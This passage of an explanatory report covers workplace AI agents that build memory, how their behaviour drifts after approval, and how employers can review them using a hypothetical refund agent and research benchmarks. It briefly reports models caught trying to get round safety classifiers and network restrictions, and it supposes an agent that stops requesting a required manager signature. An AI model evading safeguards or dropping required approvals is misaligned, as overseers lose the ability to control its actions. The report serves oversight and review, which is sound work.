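# Workplace AI agents that learn from context: how their risk changes after approval, and how to review them

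## Workplace agents with memory, and what an approval covers

A workplace AI agent is software that carries out office work in several steps with little supervision, such as answering support tickets, writing code, compiling status reports or following up on stalled projects. During 2026 several suppliers released agents that also keep notes on past tasks, corrections and team habits, and use them in later work. An employer normally assesses such an agent before giving it real work, but the agent keeps adding notes afterwards. An agent tested in winter may therefore handle the same task differently by summer, even though nobody has installed anything new.

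An agent is a language model together with its tools, instructions and stored information. The model is a program that takes in text and produces text. How it responds to a given text depends on its weights, which are numbers that its developer adjusts during training and then freezes until the next version. Its only other source of information is its context, which is all the text it receives when it acts, including standing instructions, the current task, any retrieved notes and the results from tools. Tools let the model do more than write, such as search a database, send an email or issue a payment. Permissions determine which tools and data it may use.

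Memory is information that the agent stores in one task and can bring into its context in a later one. It can be as simple as a list of text facts, each linked to the piece of work it concerns. An engineer at Asana, which makes work-management software, describes the memory of the company's agents this way in *AI Agents Built for Teams* (2026). A note that re-enters the context can change what the model does without changing its weights. When such a change lasts, it is learning from context.

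Five things, then, fix how an agent behaves at a given moment: the model version, the instructions, the memory, the tools and the permissions. Together they make up the agent state. (Two runs from the same state can still differ, because models usually choose their words partly at random, but the state fixes how likely each answer is.)

### What companies have deployed

In February, OpenAI (2026) launched Frontier, a platform where a company can build and run many agents, whether they come from OpenAI, the company itself or another vendor. Frontier connects data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications, so all the agents use the same business information. The agents also build memories from past interactions, which OpenAI claims improves their performance over time. The announcement includes several impressive customer results but no measurement of how much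 memory contributed to them.

OpenAI says on its current product page that each agent has its own identity, that customers can limit an agent's access to what a task requires, and that logs record its actions. The company is less specific about memory than about these controls. The phrase "durable institutional memory" suggests notes that serve the whole firm, but OpenAI does not specify which agents share a given memory or which employees can read and correct it.

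Anthropic documents its own product, Claude Tag, in much more detail. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), published in June, presents it as one shared agent in each channel of Slack, the workplace messaging service. Anyone in the channel can give the agent a task by tagging it, and a sample conversation in Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* shows that a colleague can redirect the task halfway through by replying in the thread. The agent works in a temporary computing environment that Anthropic releases once the thread goes quiet. Any files stored only in that environment are then lost, but the conversation and the agent's memory are kept.

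Under Anthropic's current rules, a workspace has two kinds of notes. Channel notes hold one channel's conventions, decisions and division of labour, while workspace notes hold whatever applies more widely. People can dictate a note (Anthropic's example is that reports go out as tables), and the agent writes others unprompted while it works. What it learns in a public channel may end up in the workspace notes, which it consults in all channels, even private ones. A convention that one team taught it can therefore affect its work for a team that never saw the exchange. Notes from one-to-one direct messages stay separate.

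Anyone in a channel can ask to see that channel's notes and have them corrected. Owners, who rank above ordinary administrators, can open, edit or delete the memory files directly. They also set spending limits and control access for the organisation, the workspace and each private channel. According to Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?*, they have an audit view of the agent's tasks and network calls. Anthropic claims that the agent "learns over time", so people don't have to explain the work again, but the launch post has no before-and-after comparison to support this. In its documentation, Anthropic warns that memory entries only weeks old can describe a code repository, an owner or a convention that no longer exists, and it suggests a weekly clean-up.

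The rules for memory have changed. An earlier version of Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* said that memory from public channels was automatically available across the workspace, and that when a private channel became public, new sessions stopped reading the notes from its private period. Under the newer rules, the channel keeps those notes when it becomes public, and they remain in use. Claude Tag is a public beta, so customers can expect such changes, but an employer that approved the agent under the old rules approved a different flow of information from the one it now has.

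Asana's agents, called AI Teammates, work inside its project-management software. A defined group of people, often one team, can assign a Teammate work and jointly manage what it knows. Asana's *How AI Teammates Build Memory* (2026) describes where the notes in a Teammate's memory come from. The Teammate infers some notes from feedback, such as a request to always copy in a particular reviewer on a certain type of task. Others come from users who state a rule directly or explain what a document is for. The Teammate receives the notes that look relevant at the start of a task, and more as it opens particular tasks and projects.

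A Teammate can use a memory only if the person who triggered the task is allowed to see the work that the memory came from. This is a sensible guard against leaks, but it means two colleagues can give the same Teammate the same task at the same time and get answers based on different memories. A test run by a manager with wide access can draw on memories that the agent couldn't use for a new recruit, so the results may not apply to the recruit.

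Users can inspect and delete a Teammate's memories, and Asana can show which memories entered a particular run. For example, a user can trace a report's odd format to a colleague's feedback from the week before. Asana claims that Teammates become more useful with every interaction, citing customer feedback rather than a test.

The limits on action are firmer than the limits on learning. Asana's *Understanding access control, memories, integrations, and approvals for AI Teammates and Dash* states that a Teammate cannot raise its own permissions, that it always needs a person's approval to remove someone from a task or project, and that it needs approval to delete a task somebody else created. But these limits can change too. Asana lists the approval step for adding a task to a project as temporarily switched off.

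Perplexity, known for its AI search engine, has a different product with a similar name, Teammates. Sugue (2026), in *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users*, reported in November that the company had released it as a research preview for individual subscribers and that enterprise plans did not include it by default. The agents carry over projects, skills and memory from Perplexity's existing agent system, according to Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*. Agents in the same project share context, files and instructions, and can message one another when new information arrives.

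The subscriber has most of the control in this product and approves each connection to services such as Slack, GitHub or Gmail. The agents inherit the permissions of those connections and of the project. The subscriber can also choose which model an agent runs on (Claude Opus 5.5 is the default), so an agent's memory can grow and its model can change while its name stays the same. Because the preview is for individuals, an employee who connects an agent to work accounts may be the only person who has assessed it.

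### Who tests what before approval

An initial approval is a decision to let an agent do defined work with defined permissions, based on assessment of the agent at one date. There are usually two assessments, carried out by different organisations.

The model's developer tests it first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, is a good example of the result. Its more than 190 pages cover help with weapons and cyberattacks, responses to harmful requests, malicious use of agents, honesty, and resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent will read). Unless the card states otherwise, Anthropic ran these tests on the final snapshot of the model (one frozen set of weights) with safeguards in place. Some of the evidence also comes from real use. Monitoring inside Anthropic caught occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers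 or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs.

No heading in the card's table of contents concerns memory that an agent builds up at a customer. Individual tests may have involved memory, but no developer could have tested the customer's own notes, because those notes do not exist at release. The developer's tests cover the model version thoroughly, with instructions and tools chosen for the test, but they cannot cover the rest of the agent state as a particular employer will set it up.

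A developer can also revise its risk assessment because it has learned something, even if nothing has changed at the customer's end. In July, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Opus 5, roughly the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions, as very low. By September, in the system card for two newer models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had increased its uncertainty.

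Often a third company builds the agent on the developer's model and sells it to the employer. Asana, for example, builds its Teammates on Claude, as its chief product officer explains in an interview that Anthropic published. Anthropic tested the model, Asana designed the memory and its retrieval, and the employer supplies the work that the agent will take notes on. An employer that reads only Anthropic's system card therefore learns nothing about how Asana's agent stores and retrieves those notes.

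The employer's own assessment looks at the agent in its job. It should use the real instructions, tools and permissions, and a sample of real cases, and it should settle which actions a person must check. The employer decides how much of this to do. The last of the four steps in Anthropic's launch instructions for Claude Tag is to test the agent in a private channel and confirm that it works. This is a reasonable check on the connections, but it tests an agent with an almost empty memory, because a newly created private channel has no notes of its own and a workspace that has only just installed the product has no workspace notes either. OpenAI offers more on Frontier, with built-in evaluation tools that show managers how the agents are performing as they work.

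A thorough employer assessment covers the whole agent state as it stood that day. However, the same agent can run in two states for a time. A Claude Tag thread, for instance, keeps the connections it had when it started, so after an administrator cuts off a tool, older threads can go on using it while new ones cannot. Someone made that change on a particular date, as when an employer switches models or grants a new permission. Memory, by contrast, grows through ordinary work, one correction at a time, without anyone having to decide that the agent should be different.

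### A refund agent, January to June

A hypothetical retailer wants an agent to handle refund requests. In January it tests the agent on 500 tickets and approves it. The agent reads a ticket, looks up the order and proposes what to do, and an employee checks every refund before the money goes out. After approval, the agent handles 1,000 tickets a month and keeps notes on corrections and outcomes, such as an employee adding the delivery charge to a refund or a customer writing back to complain. By June it has handled about 5,000 tickets, ten times as many as in the test, and has thousands of notes. In this simplified case, the agent's memory was empty during the test, and the retailer has changed nothing else since.

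| Part of the agent state | January test | June |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version the retailer approved | Same |
| Instructions | Refund policy and job description | Same |
| Tools | Ticket system, order records, refund form | Same |
| Permissions | May propose refunds; an employee checks each one | Same |
| Memory | Empty | Thousands of notes on corrections and outcomes |

Suppose the agent made no serious errors on the 500 tickets in the January test. If its true rate of serious errors had been 0.6 per cent, the chance of that result would have been about 5 per cent (0.994 to the power of 500). The retailer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.6 per cent. At 1,000 tickets a month, that means fewer than six serious errors a month on average, before the employee's check catches any.

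This inference holds only if the live tickets resemble the test tickets, which the retailer can verify from its own records, and the agent handling the live tickets is the same one that was tested. In February the second condition was nearly met. By June only four of the five parts of the agent's state still matched those of the tested agent.

Part of January's approval still holds for the agent in June. The agent still cannot use a tool that the retailer never gave it, an employee still looks at every refund, and the developer's tests were run on the same weights. But the error rate of 0.6 per cent came from an agent without notes. June's rate may well be lower, as the makers of such products lead customers to expect, because the agent has thousands of corrections to draw on. It may also be higher. The number of notes does not show whether the rate rose or fell, since a thousand notes on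 how to address customers could leave every refund decision as it was, while a single note on when to accept a missing receipt could affect hundreds.

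## How an agent learns without retraining

A note about missing receipts can affect hundreds of refunds only if the agent writes it in general terms, finds it when similar tickets arrive and acts on it. One correction can then change all later work of the same kind.

### One correction, step by step

In February, the refund agent gets a ticket about a kettle that arrived with a cracked lid. The kettle cost £40.00 and delivery cost £4.50. The retailer's written policy doesn't mention delivery charges, so the agent proposes £40.00. The employee who checks the proposal raises it to £44.50, because staff have always refunded delivery on damaged goods. The table follows this correction through to a ticket in June.

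| Step | What happens | Text at that step |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The agent handles the February ticket | "Kettle arrived with cracked lid. Proposed refund: £40.00." |
| Feedback | An employee corrects the proposal | "£44.50 please. Add delivery, it arrived broken." |
| Record | The agent saves what happened | "Ticket 310. Kettle, cracked lid. Proposed £40.00. Employee changed it to £44.50 to include delivery, because the item arrived broken." |
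| Summary | The agent condenses this record and four similar ones into a rule | "When an item arrives damaged, include the delivery charge in the refund." |
| Retrieval | In June, a customer reports a lamp that arrived with a broken switch, and a search of the memory adds the rule to the context | The new ticket, followed by the rule |
| Action | The agent applies the rule | "Lamp arrived with broken switch. Proposed refund: £32.50 (£28.00 plus £4.50 delivery)." |

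If the employee approves the £32.50 unchanged, that approval is feedback too, and the agent may record it as another success for the rule.

Agents can get feedback without a person. A coding agent can check whether its program ran, and some agents use a language model to judge whether a task went well. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used such a judge in *ReasoningBank*, and it was right only 72.7 per cent of the time in the part of the experiment where they checked it. They then simulated judges of varying quality and found that the agent did about equally well with judges that were 70 to 90 per cent accurate. That is reassuring for agents without a human checker, although the result comes from one set of online shopping tasks.

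Condensing records into a rule takes more judgement than saving them. All five records in the example concern damaged goods, so "include the delivery charge in refunds" would fit them as well as a rule limited to damaged goods, and it is shorter. But an agent following it would also refund delivery to every customer who returned goods because they changed their mind. Agents make this kind of mistake, and *The Memory Trap* (2026) traces it both to how they write notes and to how they later use them.

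*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) breaks writing a note into steps. The agent proposes one or more updates, a selection step chooses among them or rejects them all, and the system then commits any chosen update to memory. The paper also separates evidence that an update was useful from permission to apply it more widely. A retailer that wanted to approve new rules itself would check them just before the system commits them. Asana's check comes later. Users can see which memories a run created and delete the bad ones, but by then the agent can already use them.

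### The cycle in symbols

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, describe how an agent with memory produces an answer:

y ~ π(· | x, r(x, ℓ))

Here x is the task, ℓ is the number of past interactions, and r(x, ℓ) is what the memory returns for that task after those interactions. The model π gives every possible answer a probability, and ~ means that the answer y is drawn at random according to those probabilities.

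In the retailer's January test the memory was empty, so r returned nothing and the agent's answers came from π(· | x, ∅). In June they come from π(· | x, r(x, 5,000)). Suppose the model includes the delivery charge for a damaged lamp in 20 per cent of runs without the rule in its context and 95 per cent with it. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but the January test could have measured only the 20 per cent rate.

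The retailer can still get the first figure in June by rerunning the ticket without the memory. This figure is the no-memory baseline, and the difference between the two figures is the effect of the notes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used this comparison to study safety and found that memory caused violations more often as it grew.

The formula covers reading from memory. For writing to it, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give a more general rule:

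θ′ = f(θ, trajectory, feedback)

The symbol θ stands for the model, memory, tools and workflow, the four parts of an agent that can change through its own experience. The workflow is the order of the steps and, where several agents work together, which agent does what. The trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one task, such as reading the kettle ticket, looking up the order and filling in the refund form. The function f takes θ, the trajectory and the employee's correction, and produces the updated agent θ′.

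After the kettle ticket, θ′ differs from θ only in its memory. The next ticket starts from θ′, and by June the agent has had about 5,000 such updates. These four parts don't exactly match the five parts of the agent state. A workflow can be in the agent's standing instructions or in the program around the model, and permissions are missing because the employer sets them.

The two formulas share the memory, which f writes to during one task and r reads from during a later one. An employer can compare the memory before and after a task to see what f changed, and check a log of retrieved notes to see what r returned.

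### Six ways an agent can change

An agent can change in ways other than writing notes. How it changes matters to a reviewer because only some changes leave a record that a person can read.

| Kind of change | What changes | What a person can read afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Learning within one session | The current context | The conversation, if the product keeps it |
| Persistent memory | Notes that later tasks can use | The notes, if they are plain text |
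| Self-written procedures and tools | Saved instructions or code | The text or code, for someone who understands it |
| Changed workflow | The order of steps, or who does what | Usually the new workflow, as code or settings |
| Updated weights | The numbers inside the model | Training data and logs, but not what the model learned |
| New model from the vendor | All the weights at once | The version name and the vendor's documents |

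When an employee corrects the agent during a ticket, the correction stays in the context and can change the agent's next reply without any stored memory. It has no effect on the next ticket unless someone saves it. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes learning within a task from learning between tasks, and calls an agent self-evolving only if its updates have a lasting effect on its behaviour.

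Looking things up is also different from learning. Chen and colleagues call an agent stateful if it keeps information between turns, adaptive if it updates that information from experience, and self-evolving if it makes those updates as part of its own operation. An agent that searches a fixed refund handbook on every ticket isn't evolving in these terms, because its work never changes the handbook. A refund agent that updates its own notes from the tickets it handles is self-evolving, even if it has never trained a model.

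Instead of a written rule about delivery charges, the agent could save a short script that adds the delivery charge to the item price. The script does the same calculation every time, while the model may give a written rule more or less weight from one run to the next. But any error in the script would also be repeated every time, and the refund team may not be able to read code.

An agent can also change its workflow, for instance by looking up every order before it reads the complaint. One system that Shao and colleagues describe, AFlow, writes workflows as code, tries them out and uses the results to search for better ones. Their paper reports safety losses for all four changeable parts and also covers updated weights. In one of its examples, Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between setting itself coding tasks and solving them, and trains on the outcome. A reviewer has to test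 a model before and after retraining because its weights can't be read as a list of what it learned.

When an employer switches to a new model from the vendor but keeps the old notes, the new model may interpret the rules in them differently from the model that wrote them. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that its method lost 4 to 7 per cent less performance than others when the researchers moved stored contexts from stronger to weaker models. Even this favourable result implies that such moves reduce performance. An employer switching to a cheaper model should test it with the notes it will use.

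Some research systems store their memory of past experience as lists of numbers that a person can't interpret, but the workplace products described earlier store it as text.

### How memory designs differ

Two agents with the same model and the same 5,000 past tickets can answer a new ticket differently if they retrieve different notes. There are four basic designs, and commercial systems often combine them.

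The simplest kind of memory keeps only the most recent items. At 1,000 tickets a month, if the refund agent kept its last 100 tickets, its memory would cover about three days, and the February correction would be gone before March unless a similar case came up. This design is easy to understand, and it drops old mistakes along with old lessons. But the agent's behaviour then depends heavily on the previous few days.

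The agent finds old notes by searching for ones similar to the new ticket. The system turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same with the ticket and retrieves the notes whose numbers are closest. Ouyang and colleagues used this method. The search can bring back February's correction in June, but it can also retrieve notes that are similar without being relevant. A ticket about a broken lamp might bring up notes about lamps rather than the rule on damaged goods.

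Asana's agents use the links between notes and pieces of work, and users can also pin instructions that should always apply. A refund team could pin the delivery rule so that the agent doesn't have to find it by searching.

Summaries save space by replacing many records with a few general statements, but they also discard detail, and the loss can be sudden. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose model rewrote its entire memory after each step. At step 60 the memory was 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. One step later the model had cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the same agent scored without any accumulated memory.

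To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues store separate notes, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed. The model proposes small additions and corrections, and ordinary software merges them into the collection and removes duplicates. A reviewer can then see which notes changed without comparing two versions of one long summary.

In the fourth design, the agent keeps its memory in plain text files and edits them itself. Al-Tawaha and colleagues cite OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer and works this way, with no search layer or automatic summary. A person can open the files in any text editor and compare versions from different dates. But the agent can also delete or rewrite an important passage while doing something else, so the files are useful for review only if somebody keeps the older versions.

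### How much stored experience helps

The cleanest way to measure the value of memory is to give the same model the same tasks with and without memory. Two 2025 experiments did this without changing the model's weights.

In the experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, the agent started with an empty memory and received tasks one at a time, with no answer key. After each task it judged its own work and wrote notes from its successes and failures. Each note had a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson. The tasks included software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and web tasks from WebArena, such as using a shop, a code-hosting site and a discussion forum.

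Zhang and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to carry out each task, look for lessons in the result, and turn those lessons into notes. The tasks included AppWorld, where an agent works with simulated applications such as email, and two financial tests. In FiNER, the model labels items in company filings with one of 139 categories, and in Formula it does calculations. The scores below are percentages, and the AppWorld score is an average of four measures of completed work.

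| Tasks | Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 |
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 38.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| AppWorld, no answer key | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 56.1 |
| Formula, no answer key | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.5 | 78.5 |
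| FiNER, correct answers supplied | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| FiNER, no answer key | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 | 67.3 |

Memory helped in eight of the nine comparisons, by between 3.4 and 13.7 percentage points. The AppWorld agent scored 59.5 per cent when it started with notes that the researchers had built up from training tasks, but 56.1 per cent is the fairer figure for an agent that learns only on the job. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, memory also cut the average WebArena task from 9.7 steps to 8.3.

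The two FiNER results differ because of the feedback. When the agent learned the correct label after each attempt, its notes improved its work. Without the labels, it had little feedback to learn from and did slightly worse than an agent with no notes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading signals can pollute the memory when reliable feedback is missing. The refund agent is in a better position as long as employees check each proposal carefully. If they start approving refunds without reading them, the agent will still receive feedback on every ticket, but it will be much less useful.

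The design of the notes matters too. Ouyang and colleagues also tested AWM, an older method that stores successful routines. It lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's WebArena score from 41.7 to 40.8 per cent. On tasks that involved several websites, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 10.3 to 3.4 per cent, but this was a drop from three solved tasks to one. On the shopping tasks, adding failed attempts to AWM's memory also lowered its score. Adding failures raised the newer method's score from 46.5 to 49.7 per cent, because that method turned them into explicit warnings.

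None of these averages shows how many tasks the agent got right without memory and wrong with it. An eight-point gain could come from 8 per cent of tasks improving and none getting worse, or from 15 per cent improving and 7 per cent getting worse. An employer that has approved an agent for particular work needs to know which happened, especially if the tasks that got worse are mostly of one kind.

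These results come from models that suppliers have since replaced. *Continual Learning Bench*, led jointly by Snorkel AI and university researchers, tests newer ones. It groups 301 tasks into six sequences of related tasks. In one sequence the agent fixes 19 issues in the same codebase. In another it answers 40 questions about a database whose structure changes, so some of the agent's earlier notes become wrong. The benchmark compares each system with the same system reset after every task.

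On average, each of the 12 systems on the leaderboard gained from experience. Five use the same model, GPT-5.4. One of the five is OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which gained 0.12. The other four differ mainly in their kind of memory, so they can be compared fairly directly. In the table, a gain of 0 means the system did no better than its own reset version, and 1 would mean it reached a reference ceiling. The overall score measures every system from a common starting point. The cost is for one run through all six sequences.

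| Memory used with GPT-5.4 | Gain from experience | Overall score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past work kept in the context | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18.39 |
| A notepad | 0.156 | 0.104 | $14.28 |
| Mem0, a ready-made memory system | 0.224 | 0.148 | $18.34 |
| Agentic Context Engineering | 0.077 | 0.066 | $62.75 |

Keeping the past work in the agent's context gave the best overall score. Mem0 had the largest gain, but it started from a lower score. Zhang and colleagues' method, which had done so well on AppWorld, gained the least and cost more than three times as much as plain history. The tasks and the model were different, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that employers should be cautious about gains that a method's inventors report on tasks they chose.

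The choice of model made at least as much difference as the design of the memory. With plain history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.241, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gained only 0.036. Snorkel AI has not yet added the newest models, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to this leaderboard, although both appear on its others. Even the longest of the six sequences, at 120 tasks, amounts to less than four days of the refund agent's work.

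### When the information is already in the context

An agent can retrieve the right note from memory and still make the wrong decision. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested separately how well models use information once they have it. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing information that models were unlikely to have met in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone system. They also wrote 1,899 tasks that a model could solve using those contexts. The models did not have to retrieve anything or build up a memory, so a failure could only come from how they used the text they were given.

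The ten models in the original test solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7 per cent. A model that received the tasks without their contexts solved less than 1 per cent, so the contexts clearly helped, but far less than they could have. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on its checklist, which has about 17 items on average. A model can therefore score low even when most of each answer is right, though in a refund a single wrong item can be enough to send the wrong amount.

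Every model handled explicit rules better than patterns it had to work out from data. On the legal and regulatory rule systems, all ten solved more than 29 per cent of tasks. When they had to find a pattern in experimental data or work within a simulation, they solved about 11 per cent on average. If this carries over to office work, the refund agent should do better with a clear rule about delivery charges than with the five tickets it could infer one from. The models also did worse as their inputs got longer, which is a reason not to give an agent its entire history once that becomes large.

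These scores date from February, and more recent ones are hard to compare. AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench*, a page on a site that collects model scores and prices, ranks Tencent's Hy3 first, with 23.8 per cent, as of 1 December 2026. But it covers only three models and omits the latest from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The ranking is weak evidence that the best score has barely moved, and it doesn't show how those companies' newest models would do.

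Workplace notes are also messier than an expert's manual. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* page describes a companion test with 405 tasks based on everyday messages, fragmented notes and records of activity. These are closer to what an office agent would find in its memory.

Better handling of the context has not solved the problem so far. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) compared twelve existing methods on CL-bench and found limited gains over simply giving the model the full context. The paper also examined about 17,500 specification items (single requirements for an answer) and traced 95.5 per cent of them to the task or context. A model could therefore have found nearly all of them in the text it received. So even if the retailer finds the correct rule on delivery charges in the agent's memory, it still has to give the agent a ticket about damaged goods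 and check the amount.

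## What counts as behaviour drift

Suppose the retailer gives the agent that ticket in June and the amount differs from January's. The difference alone doesn't show that the agent has changed, because it may be due to chance or to something else the retailer altered in the meantime. Even if the agent has changed, the refund team may have wanted it to.

Behaviour drift is a sustained change in how an agent handles the same kind of task, measured against either what the agent did at approval or what the written job specification requires. Drift can be good or bad.

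In symbols, drift is the difference between two probabilities:

D(a, k, t) = P(a | k, t) − P_ref(a | k)

P(a | k, t) is the probability that the agent, in its state at date t, takes action a on a task of kind k. P_ref(a | k) is the probability of that action under the reference. For example, if k is damaged goods and a is adding the delivery charge, the earlier figures of 20 per cent without the rule and 95 per cent with it give a drift of 75 percentage points since January. If the reference is the specification, P_ref is 1 for an action that the specification requires and 0 for one that it forbids. If the specification does not cover an action, there is no reference and drift cannot be measured.

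"Sustained" rules out a change that ends with the conversation, such as a shorter reply after an employee asks for one. The definition sets no minimum duration, but a retailer could reasonably wait to call a change drift until it appears in two tests a month apart.

### Changes that look like drift

Four things besides drift can make an agent's work look different from month to month. Reviewers can tell each one apart from drift by an observation.

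| Cause | What the retailer sees | Observation that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between runs | The agent adds delivery to one refund and leaves it out of the next | Repeated runs of one ticket, from the same agent state, produce both answers |
| A change in incoming work | The average refund rises after a courier damages many parcels | January's tickets still get January's amounts |
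| A new model version | Decisions shift on the day of the switch | The old model, with the same notes, still gives the old answers |
| A change in what people ask for | Letters to customers get shorter because employees now request short ones | The old request, in its old wording, still produces a long letter |

One run per date is rarely enough to detect drift. If the agent adds delivery 20 per cent of the time, 20 runs will produce four such answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Six such answers in June would not be a sign of drift, but 19 would be a very strong sign.

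Changes in incoming work are easy to overlook, and they can move an average a long way. Suppose the agent adds delivery to 90 per cent of refunds for damaged goods and to no others. If damaged goods rise from 20 to 40 per cent of refund tickets, the share of refunds that include delivery doubles from 18 to 36 per cent. The agent's behaviour has not changed, and the retailer would see this at once if it split the figures by kind of ticket.

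Switching to a new model can permanently change an agent's behaviour, so it would count as drift under a literal reading of the definition. It is more useful to treat the switch as a replacement, because the employer can test the new model beforehand. Running the old and new models on the same tickets with the same notes shows the immediate effect. But the new model also writes the notes from then on, so its effect on the memory builds up later.

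Repeated requests can also cause drift. If employees ask for short letters often enough, the agent may save a note of that preference, and it will then write a short letter even when given the old request, which didn't ask for one.

### Choosing the reference

The delivery charge shows what is wrong with each reference. The agent has drifted 75 points from its behaviour at approval, although its refunds now match what the staff have always paid. An employer that tried to eliminate all such drift would also eliminate the learning it bought the agent for. Measured against the written policy, the agent hasn't drifted at all, because the policy doesn't mention delivery. That would still be true if the agent had learned to refund delivery to everyone.

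Three harder cases give different results under the two references.

| Case | Against behaviour at approval | Against the job specification |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops asking for a second signature that the manager always waives | Drift | A breach if the specification requires the signature, otherwise invisible |
| The agent improves on average and gets worse on rare cases | Drift in both directions, if the test separates the kinds of case | A pass, if the specification sets only an overall target |
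| The agent behaves as before, but company policy has changed | No drift | A failure under the new policy |

In the first case, suppose refunds above £200 need a manager's signature, and the agent stops asking for it after the manager has waived it 30 times in a row. This is bad drift for as long as the rule stands. The manager waived the signature only for those 30 refunds, and may not have the authority to abolish the rule. Asking may also still be useful, because a manager who would refuse one request in 20 would still waive 30 in a row about 21 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 30). A retailer that agrees the signature is a waste of time should change the specification before letting the agent stop asking.

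For the second case, suppose 3 per cent of tickets concern gifts that the recipient wants to return. Between January and June, the agent's error rate falls from 4 to 2 per cent on ordinary tickets but rises from 5 to 30 per cent on gift returns. The overall error rate falls from about 4.0 to 2.8 per cent, but at 1,000 tickets a month, errors on gift returns rise from one or two to nine. The retailer won't see this against either reference if it looks only at the total. It has to decide in advance which rare cases matter and count them separately, because the January test of 500 tickets would have included only about 15 gift returns. The good drift on ordinary tickets doesn't cancel the bad drift on gift returns, because they affect different customers.

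In the third case, the retailer extends its return period from 30 to 60 days in May, and in June the agent still rejects a return on day 45. The agent is out of date but hasn't drifted, because it would have done the same in January. The retailer should look for the cause in its own update. Perhaps nobody changed the agent's instructions, or somebody changed them but left old notes about the 30-day limit in its memory.

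An employer therefore needs to compare the agent's current behaviour with its behaviour at approval, to see whether it has changed, and with the current specification, to see whether it is acceptable. If the specification doesn't cover a behaviour, someone who knows the job has to judge whether it is acceptable.

### A drift index built on simulation

The best-known number for how soon agents drift comes from Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, which proposes an Agent Stability Index for systems of several cooperating agents. The reference is the agents' own early behaviour, in the first 20 interactions. The index combines twelve measures in four groups:

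| Group | Weight | What the three measures in the group compare |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Answers to equivalent requests, steps of reasoning, and the match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agents choose, in what order, and with what settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | How often agents agree, how many messages a handover takes, and whether each agent keeps to its role |
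| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, and how often people have to step in |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index averages the three measures in each group, multiplies each average by the group's weight and adds the results. It covers a moving window of 50 interactions, and the alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

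Rath reports that detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114. If one ticket counted as one interaction, the refund agent would reach the median in just over two days. Rath also reports that drifting systems completed 50.6 per cent of their tasks, compared with 87.3 per cent for stable ones.

These figures come from 847 simulated workflows. Rath modelled the behaviour of agents built on GPT-4 and two Claude models, generated the histories, and took the correct answers from the simulation's parameters. The speed at which agents drift therefore depends on how Rath built the simulation, and it would be evidence about workplace agents only if somebody had checked the simulation against real ones. The paper's discussion of limitations mentions financial services data and 18-month observation windows, which could lead a reader who skipped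 the method to think the data came from real deployments.

The median also depends on the threshold. Rath set the threshold for "detectable" drift at 0.85, above the alarm level of 0.75. In the paper's control group, the index started at 0.94. If it fell from there at the simulated early rate of 0.08 per 50 interactions, it would cross 0.85 after about 56 interactions. It would reach 0.75 after about 119, or slightly fewer because the simulated decline speeds up.

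The index also mostly treats change as decline. When the refund agent learns to add delivery, its answers and steps become less like January's, so its score falls even if every customer now gets the right amount. The individual measures are more useful than the total. A retailer could take several of them from ordinary logs, and a rise in the share of proposals that employees correct would be worth investigating whatever the threshold.

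### Fifty sessions with real models

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested real models on invented histories. Its benchmark, AgingBench, gives an agent a series of dated conversations with a user, such as a project manager or a software developer. The first eight sessions contain facts that never change, such as the user's library membership number. Later sessions add similar facts about other people and updates to details that do change. At ten points between session 8 and session 50, the researchers froze the agent's memory and asked it the same questions about the fixed facts. They scored each response against the correct answer, so an agent couldn't lose points merely for behaving differently.

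The main experiment covered ten memory systems in six scenarios, usually with 18 separate histories for each pairing of system and model. It measured four kinds of loss:

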